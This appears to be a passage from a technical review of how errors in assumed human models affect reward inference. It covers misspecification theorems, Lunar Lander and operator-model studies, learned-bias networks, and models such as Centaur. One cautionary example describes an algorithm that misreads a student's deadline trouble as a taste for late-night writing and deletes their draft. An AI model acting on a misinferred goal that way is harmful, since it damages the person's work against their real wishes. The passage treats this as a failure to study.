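Simulations can show that particular mistakes in a human model make the inferred reward much worse, but not whether improving the model reliably improves the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* has one theorem suggesting that improving the model might not reliably help, and another giving conditions under which it does.

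The pessimistic theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. It says that for any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose true reward is very far from the one the observer infers. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ sets whether they like low numbers or high ones. They pick 0.7, and an observer using the noisy-rational model concludes that they like high numbers. The real person follows the same model, except that if $\theta$ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than that model predicts to pick a number from an interval around 0.7 that is a trillionth wide. This exception moves less than a thousandth of the total probability, so the two models are nearly identical, but under the true model, picking 0.7 is overwhelming evidence that the person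 likes low numbers.

The paper calls this construction unlikely to arise in practice, because the exception has to fall exactly where the observer happened to look.

Its second theorem rules out such cases with a smoothness condition. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Then the expected error in the inferred reward parameters satisfies

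$$E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred value, $\theta^*$ the true one, $D$ the average divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts they will act, and $c$ a measure of how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. Reducing $D$ to a quarter halves the guaranteed limit on the distance.

The limit may still be too loose to be useful. If the person has false beliefs about what their actions do, the paper bounds $D$ by

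$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $\gamma$ the discount and $\Delta$ the largest error in the believed probabilities. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, this is $800\,\Delta$. A belief error of only 0.01 therefore allows a divergence of 8, which would permit almost any behaviour.

The experiments were more encouraging than the formula. In three small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the reward error stayed small when the simulated person differed only slightly from the assumed model. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying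 to land, and the error shrank as the researchers mixed more of the imitated human behaviour into the assumed model.

This is good evidence that ordinary human mistakes need not ruin the inference. But the case was easy, because the only unknown was the pad's horizontal position and the assumed model improved by moving directly towards the true one. A researcher who adds the wrong bias to a human model may make it less accurate.

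### Which errors are harmless?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which errors in the human model are harmless given unlimited data. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will still learn a reward with the right best behaviour if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions more often than the others. If the observer also needs the right ranking of all possible behaviours, the only harmless mistake is a wrong value of $\beta$. If the observer instead assumes the person is perfectly optimal, no mistake is harmless.

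The result about $\beta$ assumes unlimited data of one kind, so it does not contradict Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating $\beta$ harmed learning when there were only a few pieces of feedback. The short-sighted walker does not meet even the weaker condition, because their most common action is wrong.

A wrong discount or a wrong belief about the environment can also do harm. The 2023 analysis could determine only whether two rewards were equivalent, so it remained possible that a small mistake would cause only a small error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error on a scale from 0, when two reward functions rank all behaviours identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. For any mistake in the discount, however small, the error can reach 0.5, which is about the distance between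 two unrelated reward functions.

A commuter can reach work through a railway station. If we add 900 to the reward for arriving at the station and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later, the changes cancel for an observer who assumes a discount of 0.90, since $900 - 0.90\times1000 = 0$. No amount of data will let that observer distinguish the altered reward from the original. If the commuter's real discount is 0.91, the changes sum to $-10$, so the observer may settle on a reward that undervalues the station route by 10. Larger changes in the same ratio would make the error as large as we like.

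Two reward functions that are equivalent under one belief about the environment can favour opposite moves under another. Suppose someone who steps right on a slippery floor is equally likely to land to the right, upper right or lower right. One reward function gives 1 for any rightward move, straight or diagonal, and $-1$ for any leftward move. Another gives $-1$ for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Stepping right on the slippery floor earns an average of 1 under both, because $(-1+2+2)/3 = 1$, and the averages for the other directions match too. On a dry floor, the first function rewards stepping right and the second penalises it.

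### Why the results seem to disagree

The alarming theorems describe the worst reward function that fits the data, while the reassuring experiments describe what happened in ordinary cases. These can differ widely. In Freedman and colleagues' tests, the median loss was zero and the worst was 24.7. The commuter's altered reward needs terms of 900 and 1,000 to hide a difference of 10, so an algorithm that penalizes large reward terms would probably not select it.

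The results also assume different amounts of prior knowledge. The reassuring theorem requires that exactly one reward function fits best, and Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real problems. Their own examples depend on many reward functions fitting equally well. An observer who knows that the goal is a landing pad somewhere along a line has already excluded nearly all of those functions. Skalse and Abate accept that a narrower set of candidates could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is in it.

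The two analyses measure error differently, and neither measure is quite what a user would care about. Under the distance between parameters, a reward function and twice that function are far apart, although they lead to the same decisions. The ranking measure doesn't reflect how strong a preference is. With $\beta = 1$, someone who values A above B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses A 49.75% of the time. These two people are as far apart as the ranking measure allows, but either would lose only 0.01 if given the wrong option.

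The loss also depends on how the inferred reward is used. Take the operator whose delay looked like a dislike of effort with weight 0.073. A controller that imitated this person on the same machine would track just as well as they did. But suppose an engineer builds an automatic controller with no delay and has it maximise the inferred reward. It will use a gain of 3.7, which is optimal under the inferred effort penalty, when it could safely use 20. Its mean-squared error will be more than five times as large as necessary, because the inferred reward treats the operator's delay as a preference for less effort.

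On balance, the worst-case theorems are a good reason not to promise that an inferred reward is right, but they don't show that it is usually wrong. Chan and colleagues' simulations worry me more for what they describe about people than for their mathematics, because short-sightedness and optimism are common and don't depend on contrived cases.

### What extra detail gained for control engineers

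Engineers did build richer operator models. The most detailed version that McRuer and Krendel present for a single display is the precision model:

$$Y_p = K_p e^{-\tau s}\;\frac{T_Ls+1}{T_Is+1}\;\frac{T_Ks+1}{T'_Ks+1}\;\frac{1}{(T_Ns+1)\left(\dfrac{s^2}{\omega_N^2}+\dfrac{2\zeta_N s}{\omega_N}+1\right)}$$

It has nine adjustable numbers. Besides the gain and delay, two ($T_L$ and $T_I$) describe how much the operator anticipates or smooths, two ($T_K$ and $T'_K$) describe an additional lag at low frequencies, and the last three describe the muscles and the stick together. The detail is useful for questions that the crossover model can't answer, such as how the response changes when the rudder pedals are heavy. It could add little to predictions of ordinary tracking, since Jackson had found that two numbers were nearly enough for those.

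Structural models add parts that correspond to human senses. In R. A. Hess's 1980 model, much of the pilot's anticipation comes from feeling how the stick and arm are moving, rather than watching how fast the error changes. Hess later used the strength of this internal signal to predict pilots' ratings. The richer model of behaviour did help predict opinion, but only because engineers had real ratings to test it against.

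A flexible model fitted to recordings can be even richer but less useful on a new machine. A neural network trained only on people controlling a rate machine could reproduce their behaviour in detail and still fail on an acceleration machine, where people switch to a different rule. The crossover model predicts the switch with far fewer parameters because it describes how people adapt to different machines, which recordings from a single machine can't show.

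### Learning the biases from data

Researchers have also tried the flexible approach in reward learning. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, point out that picking a bias by hand can backfire. Their example is a student who allows a month for a paper, badly underestimates the work, stays up late and still misses the deadline. An algorithm that attributes this to impatience may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

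They instead trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each action. After training, the algorithm keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward function until the predicted actions match the observed ones. The simulated people moved around a grid and were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or overcautious.

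Learning the human's bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network only planned approximately, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong human model did better overall. Shah and colleagues concluded that researchers would need to combine data with some knowledge of human biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

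Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that modeling human bias can help, since observers that knew the bias exactly gained a great deal. The networks of 2019 planned poorly, and better ones should do better. Even those would still need tasks with known goals, or an assumption that people are close to optimal, to separate people's goals from their mistakes.

### Better predictions, worse goals

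De Peuter and colleagues directly tested whether better prediction leads to better inference by comparing people's choices between voting districts with separate rankings of the districts. They fitted Bradley-Terry, the model of noisy impressions, and a model that learns context effects from data. This last model lets the importance of each feature shift with the average features of the options on offer, without a theory of why it shifts. Their extended model combines these learned context effects with noisy impressions.

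| Model | Reduction in prediction loss against Bradley-Terry | Agreement with the separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | – | 0.16 |
| Learned context effects | 3.7% | 0.29 |
| Noisy impressions | 1.8% | 0.62 |
| Both combined | 4.5% | 0.53 |

The learned model predicted choices better than the model of noisy impressions, but the values inferred from it agreed much less with people's rankings. Adding learned effects to noisy impressions improved prediction again and made the agreement slightly worse, though the drop in agreement was not statistically significant. A likely explanation is that a flexible model can account for a choice by adjusting the effect of context instead of the value, so it can predict choices well even when it separates the two incorrectly.

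The comparison is imperfect because it used only six sets of rankings, and because the researchers constrained the three richer models when inferring values but not when predicting choices. They report that these constraints were essential for inferring values that matched the rankings.

Theory also helped when data were scarce. In another test, an algorithm chose up to 25 questions about rental properties for each of 75 people and then predicted their remaining answers. Both versions of the noisy-impressions model predicted better than the alternatives from the first question. The learned model needed much more data to learn effects that the theory already included.

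### Models trained on whole libraries of experiments

Data are no longer so scarce. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choices made by people who were not in its training data, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for those experiments. It could also predict choices when the cover story changed and in some new tasks.

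That is a large gain for a single model covering so many tasks, but Centaur has no separate variable for a person's goal. It predicts what people will do when they read certain instructions, whereas inferring a goal requires knowing what the same person would have done with a different goal. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested something close to this by replacing the task description with an instruction to choose a particular option. Centaur's choices often still matched those people had made in the original experiment. A person given the new instruction would have changed their behaviour at once, as tracking operators do when an experimenter changes what counts as good performance.

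A study of games by Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues, also from 2025, kept the goal separate. It collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 simple two-player games, with the payoffs shown in a table. A neural network predicted the decisions better than the leading theories did. The researchers then kept the structure of a theory in which people respond noisily to payoffs, and used a network only to predict how noisy they would be in each game. People's decisions were noisier in more complex games. This resembles the engineers' rules for predicting an operator's delay from the machine, because the network estimates the noise from the game before anyone has played it. The researchers did not hide the payoffs and try to recover them from people's decisions, which is the test preference learning would need.
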